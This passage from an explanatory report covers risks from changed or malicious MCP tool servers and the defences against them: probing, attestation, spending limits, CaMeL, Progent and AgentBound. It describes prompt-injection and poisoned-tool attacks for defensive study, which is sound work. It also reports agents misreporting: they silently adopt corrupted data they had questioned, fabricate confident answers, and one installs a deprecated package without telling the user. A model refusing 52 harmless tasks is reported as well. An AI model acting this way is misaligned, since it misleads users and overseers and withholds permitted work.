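| Accept release 1.3 for every call | All 3 ran, private | All 3 ran, public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | All 3 ran, private | None of 3 ran | 3 |

Exact pinning was as safe as the new method, but the new method needed three fewer approvals. The six calls repeat two cases, which the researchers chose because the releases treat them differently, so the result doesn't show how many interruptions a company would avoid. The saving would matter most where approvals take hours or where restarting an interrupted task takes a lot of time or money.

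However, somebody has to write and maintain the profiles. Four profiles covered 29 of 32 releases without editing. The other three were DBHub releases in which the developers had reorganised the code, and these went to a human reviewer. On a system spread over several machines, the protection added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 requests in progress at once, the system completed requests at only 62.7% of the rate it achieved without protection.

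The method also works only if the operator can identify the program behind each tool. And it only ensures that a call reaches the approved handler. If that handler was already copying invoices to an outsider when it was approved, the gateway would still deliver the call to it.

### A pinned package can still change

An operator who runs an MCP server locally can pin its version, but the code it runs may still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports on tests at the network-security company Corelight. One server, set to run a single fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of libraries over five weeks, although nobody had edited the configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography package and the MCP software development kit.

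The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and starts it. In one of Corelight's cases, the project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library. The launcher ignored this file and used the package's looser requirements, so it picked up newer libraries whenever it rebuilt the installation. This makes it more likely that newer libraries caused some of the changed responses that Chen and colleagues saw from servers with pinned versions.

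Corelight doesn't report that any of the new libraries was malicious, but FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes an attack that arrived this way. When Cursor started an MCP server, the launcher fetched a poisoned release of litellm, a library for calling language models that the server had not pinned. The malware ran on the writer's computer. The attacker didn't need to use prompt injection or tamper with the MCP server.

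Corelight also looked at 35 servers from two suppliers' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation downloaded fresh copies of libraries, either at every launch or at every new installation. The servers were not a random sample, but the cause is not specific to Corelight.

Operators can freeze the code of servers they install. Corelight did this for five servers by choosing an exact version of the code, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, turning off update checks and starting the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. Freezing also avoids most short-lived attacks, because a hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours, and a server that doesn't fetch new code in that time can't pick it up.

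### An unchanged tool can be unsafe

Frozen code doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the tests for Corelight, runs a nightly check for known flaws on the servers he maintains and updates them the next morning if necessary. Many small teams would struggle to keep up that routine.

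Some MCP servers no longer receive updates. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by the security group Glow Labs on coding agents that installed or suggested abandoned servers. These were reference examples that their maintainers archived in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them. The worst was in a tool for controlling a web browser, where a prompt injection could get the agent to run any program on the computer. The user's approval for web browsing covered that call too. The maintainers replied that they would not fix the flaws.

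In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the old package's name from its training data, and in the rest the user asked for it. That figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions where one had come up. People and automated systems have downloaded the packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, which gives a rough idea of the scale, although one user can account for many downloads. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

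In one session, the agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A check for changes would never have flagged the package, because its code would always match the published version exactly.

Pinning therefore works best as a way to choose when to update. An operator who pinned an old release of DBHub and forgot about it would have kept the gap in its read-only mode. Always taking the latest release carries a different risk, since anyone who did so with postmark-mcp would have installed the version that added an extra recipient to emails. Waiting a few days before updating and reading the code changes would help with both problems, as long as somebody does the reading and urgent fixes can skip the wait.

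### Tools that run on the supplier's machines

Customers of a hosted tool cannot freeze its code this way, because they never receive it. They can record the server's address and the tool's definition, and a client can compare them at every connection, but both can stay the same when the supplier installs a new handler. The supplier can publish a version number, but customers have no direct way to confirm that it matches the version running on the server.

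A server could show reviewers a harmless tool description and a single company a poisoned one. It would pass each customer's own check for changes as long as that customer kept seeing the same text. Ameur and colleagues point out that a public log of definitions could expose this. Customers could use the log to check whether they all receive the same definitions. MCP lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a mismatch would need an explanation but wouldn't prove an attack.

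Evidence about the running code has to come from the supplier's side. Kim and Kang mention remote attestation as a possible addition to their method. In remote attestation, hardware in the server signs a measurement of the program it has loaded, and the customer compares this with the measurement of a program they trust. The supplier would have to install the necessary equipment and let someone inspect the program. The measurement also wouldn't cover the data the tool looks up, or a language model the tool rents from another company.

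A company has more control if it runs the tool itself, but many tools are only a thin layer over someone else's service. Even if a company freezes every file in its copy of GitHub's MCP server, a call to create a repository still runs on GitHub's machines. Kim and Kang's analysis of that server therefore stops at the request it sends to GitHub. If GitHub changed how it handled the same request, all the company's hashes would still match. The company could discover the change only from its effects, for example by making a probe call (a test call whose correct result is known) and checking what GitHub had created.

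## Can the agent or its operator notice that a tool has changed its behaviour?

When a tool runs on its supplier's machines, outsiders can judge it only by its replies and effects. The agent reads every reply, so in principle it could be the first to notice a change, but in experiments agents mostly believe what the tool returns.

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this with investment advice in *AgentDrift*. They replayed real 23-step financial dialogues from ten investors, with seven models in the role of adviser. At each step, the agent used tools to look up ten stocks and read the news, then recommended three to five stocks. The market-data tool gave each stock a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative).

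The researchers ran every dialogue twice, once with correct data and once with corrupted data. In the corrupted run, a stock with risk score *r* appeared with a score of 6 − *r*, so Tesla's 5 became a 1. They changed the volatility figures to match, planted three false headlines and added a very risky fund labelled as safe. For one cautious investor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil on the correct data. On the corrupted data it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all had a true score of 4. The agent followed the same sensible rule both times and picked stocks with a score of 2 or less.

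With corrupted data, the agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. They also did so in 46% to 78% of turns with correct data, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable one counted. The corruption therefore explains only part of the 65% to 93%. The average true risk of Claude's first recommendations to the ten investors is a cleaner measure of the effect, and it rose by 1.73 points on the five-point scale.

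Corrupting the data barely changed a standard quality score called NDCG. Claude scored 0.744 with correct data and 0.723 with corrupted data. NDCG gives an agent credit for placing stocks that experts rate highly near the top of its list. The expert ratings are the same for every investor, so an agent can get about as much credit for recommending Amazon as for Verizon, even when the investor asked for safety. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for stocks above the investor's risk limit, the agents kept on average only 51% to 74% of the score they had with correct data. An operator would have had to measure suitability directly to see the problem.

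The researchers searched the agents' reasoning in 1,563 corrupted turns and reported that no agent questioned the reliability of the data. According to their appendix, however, Claude noticed in about five of its 230 turns that the risk scores seemed reversed. It used them anyway because the false volatility figures agreed with them.

The agents had little chance to do better in this experiment. They had instructions to base their answers on the tools' data, which developers commonly include to stop models from inventing facts. Each turn also began without the earlier tool results, so an agent couldn't see that a stock's score had changed since the last step. An agent that kept those results might have noticed more of the changes.

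Noticing the problem may not be enough, though. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, added a check that compared the tool's data with what the model already knew. With a leading model, the check flagged the corruption in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the recommendations were no more suitable overall. Such a check can protect users only if software or a person outside the agent acts on its warnings.

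### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Agents are much better at noticing a faulty tool when it reports an error than when it returns a believable wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and introduced a single fault partway through. In some trials, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected an argument as if the supplier had renamed it. In others, it returned a believable wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

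The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same families.

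Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned, and some agents may notice a fault without mentioning it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found this in some of the 14 models it tested. In their reasoning, the agents sometimes questioned a corrupted result and even stated the right answer, but they still gave the user the wrong one and rarely mentioned the conflict. On average, they adopted 68.0% of corrupted web search results.

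Telling the agent to check its tools has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check every result, and the share of wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports that verification prompts reduced the use of corrupted results for all three kinds of tool it tested. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that sceptical prompts brought only modest gains, and that an agent with a persistently misleading tool can do worse than one that gets no information from its tools. Such a prompt is easy to add and worth trying, but an operator shouldn't depend on it.

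### Why a flexible reader hides a fault

An ordinary program reads a tool's reply by fixed rules. If it expects a field called `amount` and the tool renames it `total`, the program stops with an error and a developer investigates. An agent treats `total` as the amount and carries on. This flexibility is a large part of why people use language models for such work, but it also means that no error alerts anyone to the new release.

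Agents can also fail to report that data is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs in which four agents used faulty tools. The agents tended to admit failure when a tool denied access outright, but they gave a confident wrong answer in up to 38% of runs when it returned only part of the data.

In the investment study, the tool gave Tesla a score of 1, which was supposed to mean low risk. This contradicted Claude's knowledge that Tesla was a risky stock. In 79% of the turns where it cited the score, Claude explained away the contradiction by describing 1 as the highest risk. Each sentence made sense on its own, so a reader who didn't know the scale would have had no reason to suspect the tool.

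Ordinary software will accept a wrong number in the right field unless a developer has written a check for it. An operator can put a strict program between the tool and the agent to reject any reply with a missing or unfamiliar field and to check simple facts, such as whether the amount paid equals the amount requested. In *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, an agent faced with a missing or renamed field passes only if it reports the anomaly.

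### Testing a tool from outside

The operator can also test the tool with probe calls, without involving the agent. When the operator approves a tool, Chen and colleagues' ProbeID system generates valid calls from the tool's schema and records the replies. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those calls and compares the new replies with the old, ignoring details that always change, such as timestamps.

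The researchers tested this check on 16 agent tasks after replacing some of the tools with altered copies. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success either way, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have seen no problem. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes missed the change. One of these tools worked on stored data, and its probes had requested data that they had never created.

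The operator can also save real calls with their correct results and replay them after an update. These cases resemble the agent's actual work more than generated ones do, but ordinary work rarely includes the unusual input that exposes a change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured a similar effect in programs that language models had repaired after software updates. In their study, 41% of the wrong repairs passed tests on typical inputs. Adding one unusual input, chosen using the release notes, cut this to 6.5%.

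Replaying saved calls to GitHub's repository tool will reveal the change only if at least one call leaves out `private`, because the old and new releases give the same result when that argument is set. An operator who reads GitHub's release notes would know to test a call without it, but a supplier can also change a tool without publishing any notes.

For some facts, the operator can check a second supplier. Two services should report nearly the same exchange rate, so a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong. But both suppliers may resell the same data and make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues tested a monitor that compared the displayed risk scores with the correct ones, and it detected every full inversion of the scores. When they shifted each score by at most one point, the changes stayed within the monitor's tolerance but still altered the recommendations 61% as much as the full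 attack did. The monitor also missed false headlines, because they contain no scores to compare.

### Checking the effect instead of the reply

A probe can reveal a change in a tool only if the operator checks what changed. The e-mail server postmark-mcp, for example, secretly copied messages to an outsider. A probe that checked only the server's reply would have passed, because the server had sent the message. Comparing the recipients in the mail service's record with the one address in the call would have exposed the malicious version as soon as it arrived. When Kim and Kang compared releases, they also relied on effects, such as whether DBHub had changed the database.

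Checking effects also helps when a tool reports a failure. A payment tool can send money and then time out before confirming the payment, and an agent that retries without checking will pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that software first check whether the intended result already exists, and retry only if it doesn't.

An operator who runs a server on its own machine can monitor what the server does as well as the result it returns. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that periodically looks for new internet addresses, unexpected file changes, newly started programs and attempts to read sensitive files. A language model then scores the change in behaviour from 1 to 5, and is told that a change alone is not evidence of malice. With a hosted tool, the operator sees only the traffic to and from the supplier, and can't see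 where the supplier sends the data next.

Monitoring where postmark-mcp sent data would not have exposed it, even on the user's own machine, because the server sent the stolen email copies through Postmark, which it had to contact anyway. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues found the same limit when they tested 91 malicious tool variants in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026). A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's own address, but none of the 20 that hid it in requests to a permitted one.

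Testing a tool that changes things can be difficult because the test changes things too. Chen and colleagues show this with a counter that adds to a running total at every call. When they probed it twice in the same session, the totals differed, so the tool failed the test even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Starting a fresh copy for each test solved this. For payments, a supplier may offer a test mode, but customers can't confirm that it runs the same handler as the live service. The operator can test the live handler by making a small payment between two of its own accounts and paying the fee.

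### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a tool misbehaves independently on a share *p* of calls, and the operator's check always recognises misbehaviour when it happens. One probe then comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* probes all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of catching the fault at least once is therefore

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To make this at least 95%, the operator needs

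*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of calls that go wrong | Probes needed for a 95% chance of catching it | Expected bad calls in 10,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

A tool that misdirects one payment in a thousand could do serious damage at a large company, and the operator would need almost 3,000 probes to be reasonably sure of detecting the fault. If the fault is ten times rarer, the operator needs about ten times as many probes.

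The same formula shows what an operator can conclude from a clean record. If *n* probes have all passed, the largest *p* that would still produce such a record 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the solution for small *p* is roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 probes without a fault, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, but no number of such probes can show that it is zero.

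Chen and colleagues compared a genuine tool with an altered copy that gave wrong answers on half of its inputs. One probe was enough to tell them apart in 40% of trials, two in 70%, four in 90% and eight in 97%. The formula predicts 50%, 75%, 94% and 99.6%, so the results are reasonably close for 30 trials.

### When misbehaviour depends on the call

The calculation fails if the tool treats probes differently from real calls. The harm depends on *p*, the share of real calls that go wrong, but the number of probes needed depends on *q*, the share of probes that would go wrong.

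A payment handler might misdirect only payments above 10,000 euros, which make up 1% of a company's payments, so *p* is 1%. If every probe pays one euro, *q* is zero and the chance of catching the fault is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0, however large *n* is. Three hundred clean probes would support a 1% limit on the fault rate only for one-euro payments.

Dates cause a similar problem. If a fault begins on the last day of the month, 299 probes sent on one afternoon in the middle of the month will all miss it. They aren't independent in the way the formula requires, because they share the same date. Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some callers, as with the calendar service that rounded meeting times only in Europe.

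An operator who tried to cover every combination of ten ranges of amounts, seven days of the week and five types of account would have 350 to test. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of calls in any one of them, the operator would need 299 probes in each, or 104,650 in all. Even then, a handler that misdirected only payments meant for one supplier would go unnoticed unless a probe named that supplier.

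An attacker who knows the probes can make *q* zero, and Chen and colleagues found that such an attacker could defeat a fixed set of any size. Choosing probes secretly and at random works better. If the attacker's tool answers correctly on a share ρ of inputs, it passes *n* secretly chosen probes with probability of about ρⁿ. Probes also need to look like ordinary calls, with plausible amounts, irregular timing and the same account the agent uses. But even secret probes can't expose a very narrow trigger. The researchers' tests caught a tool that accepted any password, but they acknowledge that a tool that accepted one secret extra password would have passed.

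A malicious supplier can also let a tool work as expected at first and change it later, as in the rug pulls that *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies. Clean probe results from that first period don't show how the tool will behave afterwards, so testing has to continue for as long as the tool is in use.

Instead of sending probes, the operator can check a random sample of real calls after they have run. If the handler can't tell which calls the operator will check, *q* equals *p*, whatever the trigger is. For payments, the operator often doesn't need to sample, because software can compare every transaction in the bank's records with the user's request. However, this finds the fault only after some payments have gone wrong. The operator must also check the right effect, since a bank record will show a wrong payee but not a copied invoice.

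### Tools whose answers vary

Some tools, such as a weather service or a tool that contains a language model, give answers that vary naturally. In Chen and colleagues' study, 16 of 59 tools varied in this way. An operator who treated every difference as a fault would get constant alarms, so the operator needs to check whether a difference is larger than usual.

Statisticians set this up as a choice between two hypotheses, that the tool is the same as before and that it has changed. A test can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real change, and making it less prone to one of these errors usually makes it more prone to the other. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to language models. The operator collects many outputs before and after a possible change and measures some feature of each, such as its length. If *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of old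 and new outputs whose value is at most *x*, the test uses the largest gap between them:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

A gap that would rarely arise by chance suggests that the tool has changed. The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen feature, so it would miss summaries that became less accurate but stayed the same length.

ProbeID compares whole replies and scores each difference from 0 to 1. For a single tool, it raises an alarm when the average difference over *n* probes exceeds the tool's normal variation by more than

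ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

where δ is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With δ at 5% and 512 probes, ε is about 0.06. The mathematics guarantees a 95% chance of detection only when the average difference exceeds normal variation by twice that, or 0.12. A change that affects one input in twenty can raise the average by at most 0.05. When the researchers tested changes of that size, 14 of 22 tools passed. They later found sharper tests that needed about half as many probes for some of the larger changes.

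An operator who tests a tool every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms. The monitoring of language-model endpoints described earlier found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one alarm in 500 would be real. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which avoids most false alarms but also misses smaller changes.

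Chen and colleagues' method compares each day's replies with the previous day's, which works well for sudden changes but less well for slow ones. In their data, the replies of a tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted slowly while its version number stayed the same. They differed from the original recording by 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00, the maximum, after 55 days. Comparing new replies with those recorded at approval, rather than with the previous day's, makes such drift much easier to see.

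Even a correct alarm doesn't show why a tool's behaviour changed. One file tool in the same study began to list an extra folder because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer. Operators therefore need time to investigate alarms as well as to run tests.

### What attestation of the running code adds

With remote attestation, the customer doesn't have to infer a change from the program's behaviour. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

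1. The customer sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's processor returns a signed report that contains this number and a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration present at the start.
3. The customer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine processor, that the number is the one just sent, and that the measurement matches an approved program.

The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old report. The supplier could also attest one machine and send the work to another, so the customer needs to know that the report comes from the machine that will handle the call. The program can guard against this switch by including its connection key in the report.

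Attestation can reveal a changed handler that probes would struggle to catch. If a supplier adds code that misdirects only payments above 10,000 euros, the program's hash changes even though smaller payments still work, so the customer can refuse to connect before any money moves.

However, the hash only identifies the program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's system, calls the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". Attestation doesn't prove that the code is correct or safe, that it does what its supplier claims, or that nobody has compromised it since it started. If postmark-mcp had run as an attested service, customers who had approved version 1.0.15 would have seen that 1.0.16 was different. But if they had then approved 1.0.16 without reading it, attestation would have confirmed that they were running the approved version, even though it was malicious.

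The measurement also leaves out the tool's data and any language model it uses through an outside provider. For example, a payment handler that looks up account numbers in a database will send money to a different account if someone changes the payee's entry. The data and the model would each need a separate check, and a customer may not know that the tool uses them.

Customers of public MCP servers mostly can't ask for such evidence yet. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish an attestation document for clients to check before accepting the server. Since public servers don't yet publish these documents, the proposal lets the client's operator sign a local statement about a server instead. That statement records the operator's decision to trust the server but provides no new evidence about what the server is running.

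## How can the damage be limited when an agent is deceived or a tool has changed?

None of the checks described so far catches every deceived agent or changed tool, so operators have to plan for the ones that get through. OpenAI designs ChatGPT on that assumption. A shop makes the same assumption when it caps the refunds a clerk can give. Whether a cap works depends on where it is enforced.

For a check to work even when the agent has been deceived, its result must not depend on what the agent has read. Ordinary code that compares an amount with a limit of 200 meets this requirement, but a model that reads the same e-mail as the agent may not. To keep working when a tool changes, a check must run outside that tool and control the tool's effects, not just the calls to it.

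### A payment agent with a daily limit

Suppose a company has 80,000 euros in its account and lets its agent pay only accounts on an approved list, up to 200 euros per payment and 500 euros per day.

If someone deceives the agent while these limits hold, an outsider whose account isn't on the list gets nothing. The agent could still pay real suppliers too much or too early, which the company can usually sort out with them. The worst case is an attacker who controls a listed account, such as a dishonest supplier or someone who has tricked an employee into changing a supplier's bank details. This attacker can take 200, 200 and 100 euros, and must then wait for the next day. If it takes *d* days for somebody to notice,

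largest loss = 500 × *d*

With a daily cap of 500 euros, a company that checks its bank statement weekly could lose 3,500 euros, and one that checks every 30 days could lose 15,000. Checking twice as often therefore halves the possible loss, as halving the daily cap would.

The exact wording of the limit also matters. If "per day" means a calendar day, an attacker can take 500 euros just before midnight and 500 just after, so a limit on any 24-hour period is safer. Simultaneous payments can also exceed the limit. If the agent has already spent 300 euros and two requests for 200 arrive together, both may pass the check, because 300 + 200 is within the limit, and bring the total to 700. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose checking the limit and setting the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. They also point out that giving each agent its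 own limit doesn't enforce a shared one, so three agents with a limit of 500 euros each can spend 1,500 in total.

These limits have a cost. The 240-euro cleaning invoice from the first section exceeds the cap, so a person would have to approve it.

Now suppose the company enforces all three limits inside the payment tool, and the tool's supplier installs a new handler without them. The agent correctly calls the tool to pay 180 euros to a listed supplier. The handler sends 80,000 euros to an outsider and returns "Paid 180.00 EUR". The limits don't stop the payment because the new handler replaced the code that enforced them.

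If the bank enforces the limits, it refuses the same transfer. The handler can then take at most 500 euros a day, and only through a listed account.

| Who enforces the limits | Largest loss if someone deceives the agent | Largest loss if the payment tool has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, following its instructions | 80,000 euros | 80,000 euros |
| A gateway that checks calls on their way to the tool | 500 euros a day | 80,000 euros |
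| The payment tool | 500 euros a day | 80,000 euros |
| The bank | 500 euros a day | 500 euros a day |

The last row holds only if the tool's access to the bank doesn't let it edit the payee list or raise the limits. Otherwise a changed handler would add the attacker's account to the list before paying it. A bank limit also protects only money, so the handler could still copy every invoice to an outsider. AP2's signed mandates can set a similar limit from outside the tool, provided the credential provider checks them.

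### Credentials that allow less

A tool uses a credential, such as a key or token, to prove to a bank or mail service that it is allowed to act. If the credential covers a whole account and never expires, a tool whose behaviour has changed can use the whole account with no time limit. A narrower credential might only allow the tool to read a single mailbox for an hour.

A user's restrictions tend to get lost before a request reaches the service. In Wei and Xiong's example, the user wants a summary sent to Alice. The agent receives a credential to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the token is valid. By then, the restriction to Alice has been lost. Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's authority by its effects, such as which data it can disclose and to whom, instead of by the tools it can call. Their proof that such limits hold assumes that each tool's stated effects are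 accurate, and a changed tool breaks that assumption. They have specified this model but not yet measured it in use.

A credential that listed the permitted recipients would have stopped postmark-mcp, if Postmark had enforced the list. Limiting the credential to sending mail would not have been enough, because the tool's normal function was to send mail.

Token expiry helps mainly against theft, because a stolen token that lasts an hour is useless the next day. It does less against a changed tool that receives a fresh token with every call. Cancelling a token also doesn't recover data that has already leaked.

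Many operators don't even require a credential. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. The surveyors tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for issuing limited tokens, and found an authentication flaw in every one.

### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

An e-mail can redirect an agent because the model that reads the e-mail also decides what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives these jobs to two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a short program. For the cleaning invoice, the program might be:

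```python
invoice = search_email("this month's cleaning invoice")
details = extract(invoice, ["payee", "amount"])
send_payment(details.payee, details.amount)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and extracts the data, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the inbox has no effect, because no step in the program forwards mail.

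A forged account number would still get through, because it arrives as data for a step already in the program. CaMeL therefore checks a set of policies before each tool call. One policy might forbid payments to any account number that came from an e-mail, but somebody has to write these policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any policies, so its results show only how well CaMeL protects the plan. The tests covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases for each of five models. In each test, a main agent passed work to several specialised agents, all protected by CaMeL.

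| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

On average, CaMeL cut the attackers' success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, with nearly all of the reduction coming from two older models. GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack without it, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered that model's usefulness by about 13 percentage points for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, which adapt to their target, have succeeded against every leading model tested against them. Claude Fable 5's low scores partly reflect its refusal of 52 harmless tasks, perhaps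 because it recognised a security test. Excluding those refusals, its task success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. For example, it can't plan how to "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list.

All the attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In one case, the main agent copied text from a website into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model treated the text as the user's request. When the researchers sent such text through a separate data channel, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the ordinary tasks.

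*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrites its text after seeing which attempts succeed. CaMeL was the most effective, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of 57 ordinary tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences.

CaMeL offers less protection against a tool's supplier. The planning model takes tool descriptions as trusted input, so a poisoned description can influence the program the model writes. If the tool's handler has changed, CaMeL still treats the handler's replies as untrusted data, but it cannot control what the handler does with a correct call.

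### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules and leaves the agent itself unchanged. One rule might allow `send_payment` only for a particular payee and for amounts up to 200 euros. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more about the task.

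An attacker could also deceive the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each revision to a solver, a program that can determine exactly whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones refused. If they do, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver will flag such a change, but the change is blocked only if the approver rejects it.

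Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every loosening of the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and each later loosening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed this approval. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and a hostile supplier could easily create such tools.

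Ma and colleagues' results for usefulness are much less encouraging. They also ran Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended coding, shopping and everyday tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate dropped from 36.7% to 1.7%. A likely reason is that Progent often permits only tools that read data when the request doesn't specify an action, so the agent can't finish the task.

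Vague requests are also the most dangerous to run without a defence. A fixed attack on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action, compared with 43.3% where the user stated the action and all its details. A specific request such as "pay the cleaner 180 euros" gives Progent something precise to enforce and the attacker less opportunity to influence the action.

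Progent has no power over what a changed handler does with a permitted call.

### Confining what a tool server can reach

An operator that runs a tool server on its own machine can directly limit which files and internet addresses the server can use. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) does this with a manifest that lists what each server needs, modelled on the permissions that Android apps request. The server then runs inside a container, an isolated environment that enforces the list.

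One test used a Google Maps server whose code replaced Google's address with an attacker's. Neither the tool's description nor its schema would have revealed this. The container blocked the connection because the manifest listed only Google's address. Another server tried to steal an SSH key. Blocking the server's network access stopped it from sending the key off the machine, and restricting its file access stopped it from reading the key at all.

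AgentBound blocked nine attacks in the public test sets, all of which needed a file, command or address outside the limits. It missed attacks that stayed within them. In one, a time server's poisoned description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which a separate wallet tool was allowed to make. AgentBound would probably have missed postmark-mcp for the same reason.

The protection adds little delay, averaging 0.6 milliseconds per operation and roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds when a server starts. Writing accurate manifests is harder. Language models drafted them for 296 popular servers, and the researchers sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Only 21 gave a verdict, and 17 of those accepted the draft. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it restricts the network, which leaves network access unrestricted during installation.

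An operator can't put a container around a tool that runs on the supplier's machines. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest how a supplier could provide similar assurance. Software analyses the tool's code and lists every kind of effect it could have. In their example, the analysis would reveal that a tool that supposedly just writes a file also sends usage data to a metrics service. The developer also puts a small sandbox around each effect, so the client can set limits for a single call, such as allowing writes only in the current project's folder.

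The client would need remote attestation to confirm that the server is running the analysed code. If a supplier added code that sent data somewhere new, either the list of effects would change or the attestation would fail. Adam and colleagues have tried a prototype on one real server. It is designed to guard against negligent or confused developers and does not cover suppliers who tamper with the server's machine or operating system.

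### Holding actions back

Some harm is visible only across several steps. For example, an agent might read error logs that contain a secret key, summarise them and post the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but the summary can expose the key to everyone in the chat.

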